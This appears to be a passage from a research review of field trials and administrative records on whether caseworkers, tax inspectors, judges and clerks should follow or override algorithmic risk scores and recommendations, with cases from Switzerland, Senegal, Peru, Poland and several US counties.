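Caseworkers who are given a risk score must still judge who would benefit from help. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) tested a tool that tried to predict the benefit directly. For each unemployed person, it estimated the result of every available programme, and of no programme, and suggested the option with the best expected result.

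Ranking people by how much a service would help them can lead to a different choice from ranking them by risk. Suppose a man has a 20% chance of finding work within six months, which a computer course would raise to 22%. A woman has a 50% chance, which the same course would raise to 65%. An office that gives the place to whoever is at greater risk of unemployment would choose the man, while one that wants the course to do the most good would choose the woman.

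The trial took place in several Swiss employment offices in 2005. In each pilot office, a randomly chosen half of the caseworkers had access to the predictions. These caseworkers could still choose any programme, and they largely ignored the tool. In a 2007 working paper, Behncke and colleagues report that access to the predictions made no significant difference to caseworkers' behaviour. The researchers suggest that caseworkers either decided to ignore the system or were too confident in their own experience.

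There were good reasons to expect the predictions to help. Caseworkers see relatively few clients and often don't learn what happens to them after they leave, whereas the tool could draw on national records. Two earlier studies, both co-written by Lechner, had found that caseworkers seemed no better than random assignment at choosing programmes.

Even so, the trial does not prove that caseworkers relied too little on the tool. They rarely acted on its predictions, so the trial could not test whether following them would have helped more people find work. Caseworkers also had information about their clients' motivation and personality that the tool lacked. Those who rejected its suggestions may have been pursuing different goals. The tool was meant to get people into work, while some caseworkers wanted clients to have time to find a lasting job, or used programmes to give them psychological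 stability.

Unchanged behaviour is still stronger evidence that caseworkers ignored the tool in Switzerland than in Colorado. The Swiss tool recommended a particular programme, so caseworkers who took it seriously should have changed some of their choices. In Colorado, a team could use a score to understand a family's history without becoming more likely to investigate.

Behncke and colleagues conclude that caseworkers need to be rewarded for following a tool or given less freedom to ignore it, though they recognise that limiting freedom can reduce motivation and waste caseworkers' private information. A Canadian system had already been stopped before it was fully operational because caseworkers objected, partly for fear of losing their discretion. In the Colorado trial, workers used the tool regularly without any penalty for ignoring it, which suggests another approach. Their managers encouraged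 them to check it at a fixed point in the meeting, and it summarised records they would otherwise have had to piece together. This may explain why they used it more than the Swiss caseworkers did, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Few places and close ties

These results come from very few places. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) says that earlier studies of such tools disagree and have low external validity, meaning their results may not hold elsewhere. The Colorado county is 92% white and richer than the national average. Its agency investigates about 30% of reports, compared with about 50% nationally.

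The Colorado trial also had problems with its random assignment. A coding error by the tool's developers overwrote some families' assignments, and Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children as a result. The attempted correction then moved 80 children from the control group to the intervention group. If none of those 80 had had any of the hospital visits in the index, the estimated reduction in harm would be 0.041 standard deviations instead of 0.050, and no longer significant even at the 10% level. This assumption is deliberately extreme, but it shows that the main result is not far from the threshold for statistical significance.

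The same teams handled families with and without scores, so workers might carry habits from one group to the other, as Wang and Baiocchi warn. Grimon and Mills found no clear sign of this, but their estimates were imprecise. The Swiss trial avoided part of the problem by randomising caseworkers, although colleagues in the same office could still discuss the predictions.

Hospital records depend less on the agency than later reports do, but the agency can still affect them. An investigator may send a child to a doctor, so Grimon and Mills left out the first 30 days. Parents who fear another investigation might also avoid hospitals, but the total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so avoidance is less likely to explain the fall in harm.

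The links between evaluators and developers are another reason for caution. Vaithianathan's centre built the Colorado tool and supplied the scores and random assignments, and the trial belongs to a wider research programme that she helps lead. She also co-wrote *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026), which studies a similar tool in a large American county. However, Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance, used hospital data that the developers did not have, and published corrections that weakened their own findings. The Swiss researchers also had a stake in their tool, since earlier work by Frölich and Lechner had motivated the trial and the Swiss government helped fund it. They still reported that caseworkers ignored the tool.

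## Field trials that replaced officials' choices with an algorithm

A trial in which an algorithm makes some of the decisions and officials make the rest can give better evidence of whether officials are wrong to reject its advice. The Swiss trial could not show whether caseworkers were wrong to ignore their tool. Override rates cannot show this either, because nobody sees what following the advice would have achieved. In Colorado, the law did not allow an algorithm to make some of the decisions. If the algorithm's decisions turn out better, officials who reject its advice are probably relying on it too little, but ordering them to follow it would do harm if their own decisions turn out better.

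Two trials of this kind took place in Senegal's tax administration and one in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, and none concerned aid or welfare. They compare always following the official with always following the tool, so they don't show how well officials would do if they saw the tool's advice. Average results can also hide the kinds of case in which the one that did worse overall, official or tool, is the better guide.

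### Tax audits in Senegal

Before 2018, Senegal's tax inspectors chose all the firms they audited. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which about half of the firms were selected using a risk score instead. Tax offices chose half of the full audits, in which a team of inspectors visits the firm and can request information for up to a year. The other half were selected using the score. For desk audits, in which one inspector checks a firm's records from the office, inspectors chose 45% of their own cases, another 45% were selected using the score, and the researchers picked the remaining 10% at random.

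The score combined two kinds of warning sign. The first was a discrepancy between a firm's tax return and outside records, such as customs data. For example, a firm might declare sales of 100 million francs when state bodies alone had paid it 150 million. Outside records existed for only about 28% of taxpayers. The second was a figure that was unusual compared with similar firms, such as a restaurant's profit margin that was far lower than those of other restaurants. The researchers used a fixed formula that inspectors could understand, partly because there were too few records of past audits to train a machine-learning model.

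*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of the results, reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had selected it. The audits the algorithm selected detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The version of the paper that the Centre for Economic Policy Research issued in September 2025 gives different figures for the two gaps, 18 points and 89% (Bachas and colleagues). An older copy of the World Bank abstract has the same figures, so the World Bank evidently revised the paper under its original number. The lower figures also appear with the computer code released early in 2026 (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). World Bank reviewers ran the code on the restricted tax data and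 confirmed in their report on the third submission that it reproduces every table and figure in the main text (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). The revision may have come out of this check, but neither the new abstract nor the review gives a reason. The review supports using 47%, though the reviewers tested only whether the code produces the published numbers, not whether the analysis is right.

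The estimate of evasion had already changed before then. The 2022 paper found no statistically significant difference in payments from the two kinds of audit, and in a 2024 abstract Brockmeyer still described the amounts of evasion as similar. By contrast, every version found that inspectors carried out fewer of the algorithm's audits. The gap was only 4 points in 2022, but that figure covered all audits started, both full and desk, and inspectors' reluctance was stronger for full audits. The later figure of 18 points referred to full audits, according to the International Growth Centre.

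### Why inspectors left audits undone

The algorithm selected half of the programme's audits, but inspectors could in effect override it by not carrying them out. Whether skipping an audit was sound judgment or under-reliance depends on what the audit would have found.

The main evidence that inspectors judged well is the evasion that audits uncovered. In the 2022 results, the algorithm's audits that inspectors started were 5 percentage points less likely to uncover evasion than the audits inspectors chose themselves. If inspectors had dropped the algorithm's least promising cases, the ones they started should have been its best. More audits that find no evasion also mean that more honest firms have to deal with an inspector. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, and they cite the inspectors' expertise, the complexity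 of the task and the limits of the data as reasons.

But inspectors may also have found less in the algorithm's cases because they put less effort into them. The trial did not change their pay or career incentives, so they could work harder on their own cases even though their superiors pressed them to treat both kinds equally. An inspector who expects to find nothing in a case and spends little time on it will probably find nothing, and will then trust the algorithm's next case even less.

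One part of the trial suggests that effort did matter. Bachas and colleagues randomly selected some desk audits and gave inspectors a summary of each firm's main risks and detailed outside records about it. This made inspectors more likely to start the audit but did not significantly increase what they found. Inspectors had therefore probably left some audits unstarted because of the work they expected, not because they knew something about the firm. This explanation fits full audits less well because, according to the trial's registration, *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, inspectors already received the three main reasons for each full audit that the algorithm selected.

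Brockmeyer reported that the firms' recorded characteristics could not explain why inspectors carried out fewer of the audits the algorithm selected. Inspectors may have known things about the firms that the data did not record, or they may simply have been reluctant to do these audits. IGC favours reluctance as the explanation and describes implementation as the main bottleneck.

The inspectors also chose larger firms, with revenues 50 to 80% higher on average than those of the algorithm's firms. The algorithm ranked firms within groups of comparable firms. If both sets of firms had evaded the same share of their revenue, the algorithm's firms would have owed about 33 to 44% less simply because they were smaller. This calculation is rough, since the revenue figures come from the 2022 paper, but it suggests that much of the 47% gap could reflect the algorithm's choice of smaller firms rather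 than a failure to recognise evasion. If so, the tax office could improve the tool by ranking firms by the amount of money at stake.

Because of selective labels, nobody knows what the audits that inspectors skipped would have found. Inspectors also carried out some audits that were not in the annual programme. If they skipped weaker cases to make time for these, that was sensible, but if they did nothing useful with the time, even a mediocre audit would have been better. A tax office could find out more by having a separate team audit a random sample of the skipped cases.

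The trial is a good reason not to make inspectors follow this score in every case, but it does not show that they were right about every audit they skipped. In the 2022 results, at firms with outside records, audits selected by the score were more likely to uncover evasion than those selected by inspectors. At firms without such records, they were less likely to. Inspectors were therefore more likely to be wrong when they dropped a file with customs data than when they dropped one with only the firm's own return.

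### Property values in Dakar

Officials did much worse than an algorithm in Senegal's other trial, on the annual property tax. The tax depends on the rent a property earns or could earn, but most rental agreements are informal and the administration has little information about them. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026) compared ways of estimating rents during a property census in Dakar, the capital, mostly between 2021 and 2023. The trial covered 94 neighbourhoods with about 41,600 properties.

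- **Officials' judgment:** In 47 neighbourhoods chosen at random, officials asked occupants about the rent. If nobody could answer, or the figure seemed unrealistic, the officials made their own estimate.
- **Hybrid:** In the other 47, officials recorded 18 features visible from outside, such as the state of the fence and the type of garage. An algorithm combined these with the property's location and built area. The officials did not see the result.
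- **Pure rule:** For the same 47 neighbourhoods, Knebelmann and colleagues also calculated values from location and built area alone, without any information from officials.

The researchers hired licensed property assessors, at ten times the officials' daily fee, to judge the results. The comparison uses 2,289 properties that the assessors valued independently. It avoids the selective labels problem because the assessor's value is available whatever the official or algorithm decided.

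| | Officials' judgment | Hybrid | Pure rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap from assessors' values, compared with officials | – | 45% smaller | 56% smaller |
| Effective tax rate on the most expensive fifth of properties | 1.7% | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Even the pure rule undertaxed the most expensive fifth of properties, for which the tax code implies a rate of 8.6%. Under the officials' valuations, owners of the cheapest fifth paid 3.8%, more than twice the rate for the most expensive fifth. Owners of similar properties also received very different bills, and differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in the gap between their valuations and the assessors'.

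The hybrid should have been more accurate than the pure rule because it used more information. When Knebelmann and colleagues tested both on data that the assessors had collected, the hybrid's average error was 30.6%, compared with 34.8% for the pure rule. It did worse in the field because officials recorded some of the features wrongly. Staff can therefore make a tool less accurate by entering wrong data, even if they never reject its output. The result does not show that letting officials override the algorithm would have made it less accurate, because the officials only supplied data and did not review its advice.

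Bribes might explain why officials undervalued expensive homes. To test this, Knebelmann and colleagues asked them to value properties from photographs, in an exercise where the officials had nothing to gain. The officials still undervalued expensive properties, which suggests that they did not know enough about prices. They were temporary employees with four days of training. They also valued the same property 31% lower when the researchers described its owner as retired, although retired owners in Dakar did not have lower incomes or cheaper homes.

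One objection is that the trial used the assessors' values both to build the algorithms and to judge them. Knebelmann and colleagues therefore tested the algorithms on properties they had not used to build them. They also built versions from values in their own surveys, which were less accurate but still beat the officials. A more serious objection is that the assessors saw the properties only from outside, so an official who had learned the true rent from a tenant could be right and still count as wrong. The assessors' values correlated fairly closely with reported rents for fully rented properties (0.74), but they were much higher on average than the values owners gave in an earlier survey. This gap may arise because the two sets of properties differ and owners may understate values. But if the assessors' values were too high, officials undervalued properties by less than the trial suggests.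 Overly high assessments would not explain why different officials gave such different values to similar properties.

Officials were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue properties in the cheapest fifth. They also came much closer to the algorithm's performance when they had met the owner or when the property was rented, presumably because they could learn the actual rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overtaxing cheap homes should use officials' judgment for the bottom fifth and the algorithm alone for the rest. An office that did this would still need the algorithm, or some other rough estimate, to identify the bottom fifth.

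### Assigning cases in Peru

In Peru, an algorithm replaced managers' decisions about which legal analyst should handle a case. The country's environmental enforcement agency had a backlog of cases against firms in 2023 and hired dozens of temporary analysts to help. Managers usually assigned the cases, but the agency wanted to spread the work more evenly and prevent cases from expiring. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, report a randomised trial of the algorithm with 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

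The algorithm solved a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable set of items into a limited space. Here the items were cases and the space was each analyst's working time. The algorithm used each case's complexity to estimate how long it would take, and also accounted for its legal deadline. It drew up lists of cases for every analyst. The agency then deleted the control group's lists and asked managers to distribute those cases themselves, so both groups drew on the same pool of cases. The final sample had 39 analysts with cases assigned by managers and 56 with cases assigned by the algorithm.

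Analysts completed about 40% of cases by the end of the year. Automated assignment reduced this share by about 5 percentage points, equivalent to about 42 of the 833 cases in the algorithm group. The agency also showed suggested completion dates for a random selection of cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Neither change affected the size of fines or the number and outcome of appeals.

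Both effects are uncertain, because they are significant only at the 10% level and only after adjustment for the characteristics of analysts and cases. Without adjustment, the estimate for automated assignment is a fall of 4.3 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is compatible with no effect. The agency also cancelled some lists before the trial began, reducing the control group from 46 lists to 39 but the algorithm group only from 58 to 56. If the cancelled lists would have gone to slower analysts, the managers' results look better than they should. Ferreira and Cermeño León add that managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider, which may have improved their choices.

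The paper attributes the fall to the loss of managers' private information. Managers could know who wrote well, who was familiar with an industry and who was reliable under pressure, and they tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts. The algorithm had no data on these qualities, and the agency hired 34 of the analysts only after the algorithm had drawn up the lists. This explanation is plausible, but more than 60% of the analysts had joined that year, so managers did not know them well either. The effect of automated assignment also did not differ significantly with the analyst's experience or the complexity of the case, although a trial with 95 analysts could easily miss such a difference. The algorithm also made workloads more equal, which may have slowed completion if the fastest analysts received fewer cases than managers would have given them.

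Managers did not see the algorithm's lists, so the trial cannot show whether managers would have improved the lists. Ferreira and Cermeño León note that a system that made recommendations and let people override them might have done better than full automation. The suggested dates are some evidence for leaving people in charge, since analysts were free to ignore them. The dates helped mainly with cases that managers had assigned.

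### When following the algorithm would have been right

The three trials suggest that the case for following an algorithm depends on whether it has good data and whether officials know something important that is missing from those data.

| | Senegal tax audits | Dakar property values | Peru case assignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials' information | Experience of firms and audits | Little knowledge of prices, but some contact with occupants | Knowledge of analysts' skills |
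| Algorithm's data | Outside records for about 28% of taxpayers | Location, built area and 4,916 professional valuations | Case complexity, deadlines and expected working time |
| Type of algorithm | Fixed risk formula | Statistical model fitted to known values | Optimisation of workloads |
| Which did better | Inspectors | Algorithm, especially the pure rule | Managers, on weak evidence |

The Dakar algorithms learned from thousands of cases in which a professional had supplied the answer, whereas the audit formula relied on general signs of risk because its designers had little data on which firms had evaded tax. Knebelmann and colleagues point to this difference and also describe the audit inspectors as highly skilled. The complexity of the algorithm is less important and does not explain these results, since the pure rule in Dakar used very few facts about each property and a more sophisticated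 model would have brought only moderate gains in the audit trial.

Comparisons between the trials are weak evidence because the tasks, staff and countries differ in many other ways. The research teams also overlap. Sarr, who works at Senegal's finance ministry, co-wrote both studies there, and Ferreira co-wrote the audit study and the one in Peru. Comparisons within each Senegalese trial are more convincing because they involve the same staff and tool. The audit score did better than inspectors when it had outside records, and the property officials came closer to the algorithm when they could speak to an owner or tenant.

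An office could therefore set different rules for different kinds of case. If a housing score is accurate for applicants with complete records, a caseworker has little reason to reject it for one she has never spoken to. She should have more freedom to reject the score when the records are old or the applicant has told her something new, as the man with the score of 3 did. The office would first need to check the score against known outcomes for each kind of case, which is difficult because of selective labels.

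Any lesson for humanitarian aid is an inference from tax and enforcement work. The closest parallel is the use of visible features to estimate a household's poverty. As in the Dakar hybrid, field staff record information about a home and an algorithm uses it to produce an estimate, so recording errors could make the estimate wrong even if the formula is accurate. Leaving out staff observations, as the pure rule did, would avoid those errors but could work poorly for the households an aid agency wants to reach. They are more likely to live in the cheapest homes, where officials in Dakar still had an advantage over the algorithm, and a family that the formula wrongly rates as too well off could lose its food or cash.

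## Records of when officials override deployed tools

Few public offices will ever run a randomised trial, but many already have records of what their tool advised and what staff then decided. These records cover years of ordinary work with real consequences. But staff choose which advice to override, and the cases they choose differ from the rest, so the most informative studies use an accident or a rule change that altered the advice for reasons mostly unrelated to the people concerned. All the studies below come from public offices and courts in the United States and Poland, and none come from aid agencies.

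### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced its family screening tool in August 2016. A hotline worker decides whether the county should investigate a report, using the caller's account, the family's records and a score from 1 to 20. In the first version, one model predicted whether a child would go into foster care and another whether someone would report the child again. The screen showed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a child scored 18 or more for foster care, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

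The county later discovered that its database had been sending the tool zeros in place of some real values, so workers had seen wrong scores in some cases, though most were close to the right ones. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They point out that it would be unethical to run a trial that deliberately showed false scores.

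*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines 11,802 reports. Workers investigated 66% of the reports with a flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. The difference was larger when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% when the correct score was higher and about 30% otherwise. They seem to have chosen well, since after investigating, the county offered services to more than half of the families with underestimated scores in this range, compared with 15% of the others. The score could not have directly influenced the decision to offer services, because investigators do not see it.

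This doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. Workers who ignored the score and read the file would have produced the same pattern, because they still had the correct records on another screen. But a later analysis shows that workers were not ignoring the tool altogether. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) compared 12,680 reports from before the tool with 10,946 from after it. Workers investigated a larger share of the reports whose corrected score qualified for a flag (77%, up from 65%) and a smaller share of the rest (49%, down from 61%).

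But the flag seems to account for most of the change. Once Fogliato and colleagues controlled for the flag, scores and decisions were about as closely related as they had been before workers could see the scores, although further checks suggested that scores had some influence on decisions about high-scoring reports. For lower-scoring reports, some of what looks like skilled correction may have been workers ignoring the score, similar to the disregard for middling scores that Eiermann and colleagues found.

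The errors were also not random. Zeros in place of real counts would probably lower scores most for families with long histories, and Fogliato and colleagues found that families with underestimated scores were more likely to receive services than other families with the same corrected score. The comparison is therefore less clean than it would have been with random errors. Still, workers did not simply follow the displayed scores, which would have led them to pass over many of these families.

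The evidence is less reassuring for reports flagged by mistake, of which there were only 41. Workers appeared to investigate these more often than similar unflagged reports, and the investigations appeared less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the strict threshold of p < 0.01 that Fogliato and colleagues used, but together they are weak evidence of automation bias. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because workers could reject wrong flags more often than right ones and still follow too many wrong ones. Requiring a supervisor's approval to disagree with a flag may have contributed.

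De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to the original records was one reason workers did so well. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. Staff who have only worked with the tool might do worse, which the county could test by comparing the two groups. If the screen had explained each score by listing its inputs, workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

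### Two comparisons for racial gaps

When workers depart from the score, they also change which families the county investigates. Fogliato and colleagues compared reports involving at least one Black child with all other reports, and estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had selected the highest-scoring reports at the same overall rate.

| Share of reports investigated | Involving a Black child | Other reports | Gap |
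| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers with the tool therefore produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), another study of the county, reached a similar conclusion, even though reducing racial bias was one of the county's main reasons for adopting the tool. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign of selective adherence, in which workers follow the score more readily for one race than the other. The smaller gap came from workers using facts other than the score.

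Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the tool alone is the wrong comparison, because the county never meant it to work without people. They compare workers' decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, workers were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among families with the same score, the gap was about 6 points before the tool and fell by 3.1. The gap in how often children were in foster care within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or roughly half.

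Fogliato and colleagues found no such change, but they had far fewer reports, and their data ended in 2017. They also estimated a smaller gap for reports that qualified for a flag, though the estimate was not statistically significant. The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do.

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap narrowed mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default was to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that investigations of such reports rose for both races, slightly more for white children. The default may therefore have narrowed the gap by leading workers to investigate high-scoring white families they would not have investigated before. If so, following the tool made the gap smaller than it had been before the tool was introduced, and overriding it kept the gap smaller than the tool alone would have produced. A county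 cannot narrow the gap just by telling staff to follow the score more, or less.

A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that workers wrongly investigated fewer families and wrongly passed over fewer children of both races, but the researchers identified these errors from later removals, which are also the agency's decisions. Coauthor Vaithianathan helped develop the Allegheny tool, so an independent team should repeat the analysis.

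### A score that appeared only in the morning

In December 2021, a large county in the western United States gave its screening teams a score similar to Allegheny's, but without the flag. Each team, made up of a supervisor and up to three caseworkers, had an hour to discuss up to four reports. It could dismiss a report, order a formal investigation or choose a less intrusive family assessment. Because of a limit in the county's software, the score could appear in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan used this difference to estimate the score's effect from 129,479 observations between October 2020 and September 2023, each covering one child in one report.

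Access to the score had small effects. Teams took up fewer low-risk reports, and sent more of those they did take up to the less intrusive assessment. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. In Allegheny, where a high score triggered a default and a supervisor's check, the largest change was at the top of the scale. In this county, a high score triggered nothing. Access to the score did not lead this county, or the one in the randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, to investigate more high-scoring children. The rule attached to a score seems to affect decisions more than the number does, although the counties also differ in other ways.

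The study is weaker than its large number of observations suggests. Haim and Vaithianathan did not know which of the meetings held before the tool was introduced took place in the morning, so their direct comparison of morning and afternoon meetings covers only 12,243 observations from afterwards. In these, morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. If the score made teams take up fewer reports, morning teams must have been more inclined to take them up for some other reason, and nobody can check whether they already were before the tool. One passage in the results also attributes the overall effect to an increase in low-risk reports taken up, which contradicts the abstract. The effect is probably small, but its direction is less certain than the abstract suggests.

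The effects faded after the early months, possibly because staff lost interest in the score. But Wang and Baiocchi warn that caseworkers signed up for meetings to suit their own schedules, so they could have carried what they learned from the score in the morning into afternoon meetings. That would shrink the difference between the meetings even though the tool still influenced decisions.

### How good judges' overrides are

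The best measurements of whether overrides help come from bail cases, in which a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. Many American courts give the judge an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Selective labels are a problem here too, because researchers can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) deal with this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* by using differences between judges. Their method has four steps.

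1. The court assigns cases to judges in a way that is close to random. The judges therefore see similar defendants, but some judges release many more of them than others.
2. Among defendants with similar risk scores, the researchers look at how misconduct rises as judges become more lenient. They extend this trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, which gives an estimate of the misconduct rate for all defendants with that score, including those in jail.
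3. They use these estimates to work out how much misconduct would have occurred if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as a particular judge, starting with the lowest scores.
4. They compare this with the misconduct of the defendants whom the judge really released.

Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants with a particular score, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. A second judge releases 75%, with a misconduct rate of 21%, and a third releases 90%, with a rate of 24%. The misconduct rate rises 3 points for every 15-point increase in the release rate, so it would be about 26% if everyone were released. The researchers can then use 26% as the misconduct rate for everyone with this score without seeing what the detained defendants would have done.

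Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct. If releasing the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have led to only 13 cases, the judge's overrides caused 3 more. The comparison has to keep the number of releases the same, because otherwise a judge who detained nearly everyone would look accurate. The second step is the weakest because, if few judges release almost everyone, the estimate depends on the trend continuing beyond the range of the data.

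Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most made overrides that were no better than the same number made at random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the abstract of *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The evidence on why is only suggestive, but these judges seem to have made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events. A judge who overreacts might, for example, detain many more people after one defendant commits a shocking crime on release.

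For most of these judges, overriding the algorithm was under-reliance on average, at least if the aim was to prevent misconduct. A judge may also care whether detention will make a defendant lose a job or leave children without a parent, and a release for that reason can count against the judge in this comparison. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* covers one American city, with data from October 2016 onwards.

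Departures from the score often looked sensible in Allegheny County, in apparent contrast to these results, but the hotline workers there had a much easier task. They had to make up for facts that had dropped out of the score, and they could see those facts in the file. A judge who overrides a score based on correct data has to predict human behaviour better than the algorithm does. An office should therefore expect better results from overrides that cite a missing or outdated fact than from those that rest on a general impression.

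Removing discretion from every judge would lose the benefit of the 10% whose overrides help. A court could instead give more discretion to judges with a good record, but identifying them requires many cases, assigned to judges close to randomly. A housing office with 15 caseworkers would have trouble telling skill from luck.

### Recommendations as cover against blame

If most overrides make decisions worse, an office might add an explicit recommendation to encourage staff to follow the tool. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* shows that this can work even when the recommendation contains no new prediction. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023) summarises the design. Judges in Kentucky already saw a risk score for each defendant before June 2011. From that month they also received a recommendation, but only for defendants whose scores were below a cut-off.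 If the recommendation itself had no effect, decisions just below the cut-off should have kept following the same trend as those just above it.

Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. For example, if judges had previously been lenient with 40 of 100 such defendants, they would now be lenient with 52 to 56. This estimate is lower than the 50% Albright reported in a March 2024 version, but it is still large for a recommendation that gives judges no new information about the defendant's risk.

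Albright's proposed explanation is that recommendations reduce judges' liability for mistakes. If someone commits a crime after being released, a judge who followed a recommendation is less exposed to blame because she can point to it. Another version of the abstract says more broadly that recommendations change the burden of certain decisions, which could also include the trouble of explaining a departure. Judges may also have read the recommendation as a statement of what the state wanted. The results fit the blame explanation but do not rule out the others.

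A housing caseworker has a similar incentive to follow the score if she expects less blame for mistakes that match it. Training on the tool's errors would do little to change that incentive, because she may already know that the score is wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of sentencing in Maryland that fits the same idea, in which human errors had made some recommended sentences wrong. Judges became more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but tended to discount mistakenly high ones. A recommendation that is too low gives a judge a justification for leniency that would otherwise look risky. The judges may also simply have thought many of the normal sentences too harsh.

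Judicial elections provide another test, because they change how much attention voters pay while the algorithm stays the same. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the election. Their release decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

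This is good evidence that fear of blame affects decisions, but weaker evidence that judges use the algorithm to deflect blame. A judge worried about voters might detain more people even without an algorithm, and detaining high-risk defendants would look like following its advice. Either way, public pressure brought judges' decisions closer to the algorithm's recommendations without an obvious gain in safety.

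However, Fogliato and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which social accountability reduced automation bias. The effect of accountability may depend on what people have to answer for. Someone who must justify a whole set of decisions has a reason to check the evidence. An elected judge mostly has to answer for released defendants who commit crimes, and hears much less about jailed defendants who would have been harmless if released.

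Some judges may also value protection from blame more than others do, or value it more with some defendants. In the March 2024 version, lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, because judges differed in how closely they followed the advice. Fogliato and colleagues describe two sources of the gap from Albright's earlier work on Kentucky. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The second pattern is what selective adherence would look like among real officials, but it is not proof, because two defendants with the same score can still differ in ways that matter to a judge.

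### Polish job centres

If staff follow recommendations to protect themselves from blame, they should seldom override them, and some deployed tools have override rates close to zero. The best-known example is the profiling of jobseekers in Poland between 2014 and 2019. As GISWatch describes it, a job-centre clerk interviewed each unemployed person at a computer. The system scored each answer and each piece of demographic data from 0 to 8 and used the total to place the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, according to HIIG, a German research institute.

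Clerks could change the result given by Poland's system for profiling unemployed people, but they reportedly did so in only about 0.58% of cases. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, an early report published in October 2015 by the Polish digital-rights organisation Panoptykon (2016), criticised the system as opaque and discriminatory.

Many job centres relied on the computer's profiling despite having little faith in it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. HIIG says the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so clerks may have kept results they disagreed with.

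Some disagreement may also be missing from the log. HIIG reports that unemployed people tried to manipulate the system, and clerks could have done the same because they entered the answers. A clerk who thought a woman belonged in the second profile could record an answer about her willingness to work that would put her there. The log would then show that the clerk agreed with the system.

A more basic problem is that nobody knows how many results clerks should have changed. A rate of about 0.5% would be excellent if the system put 5 people in 1,000 in the wrong profile and clerks corrected those 5, but if it put 200 in the wrong profile, the same rate would mean that nearly all of the errors stood. Even then, the clerks over-relied in the strict sense only if their own judgment would have been better. There was also no agreed right answer to count errors against, because a profile is partly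 a policy decision about who deserves which help. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* adds that the law contained only basic information about how the profiling worked, which made it hard to show that a result was wrong.

Human review changed only 0.58% of results. That figure doesn't show whether the clerks trusted the system too much, feared the consequences of changing a result, or agreed with most of the profiles. The government ended the system after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the system used.

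### The immigration detention tool

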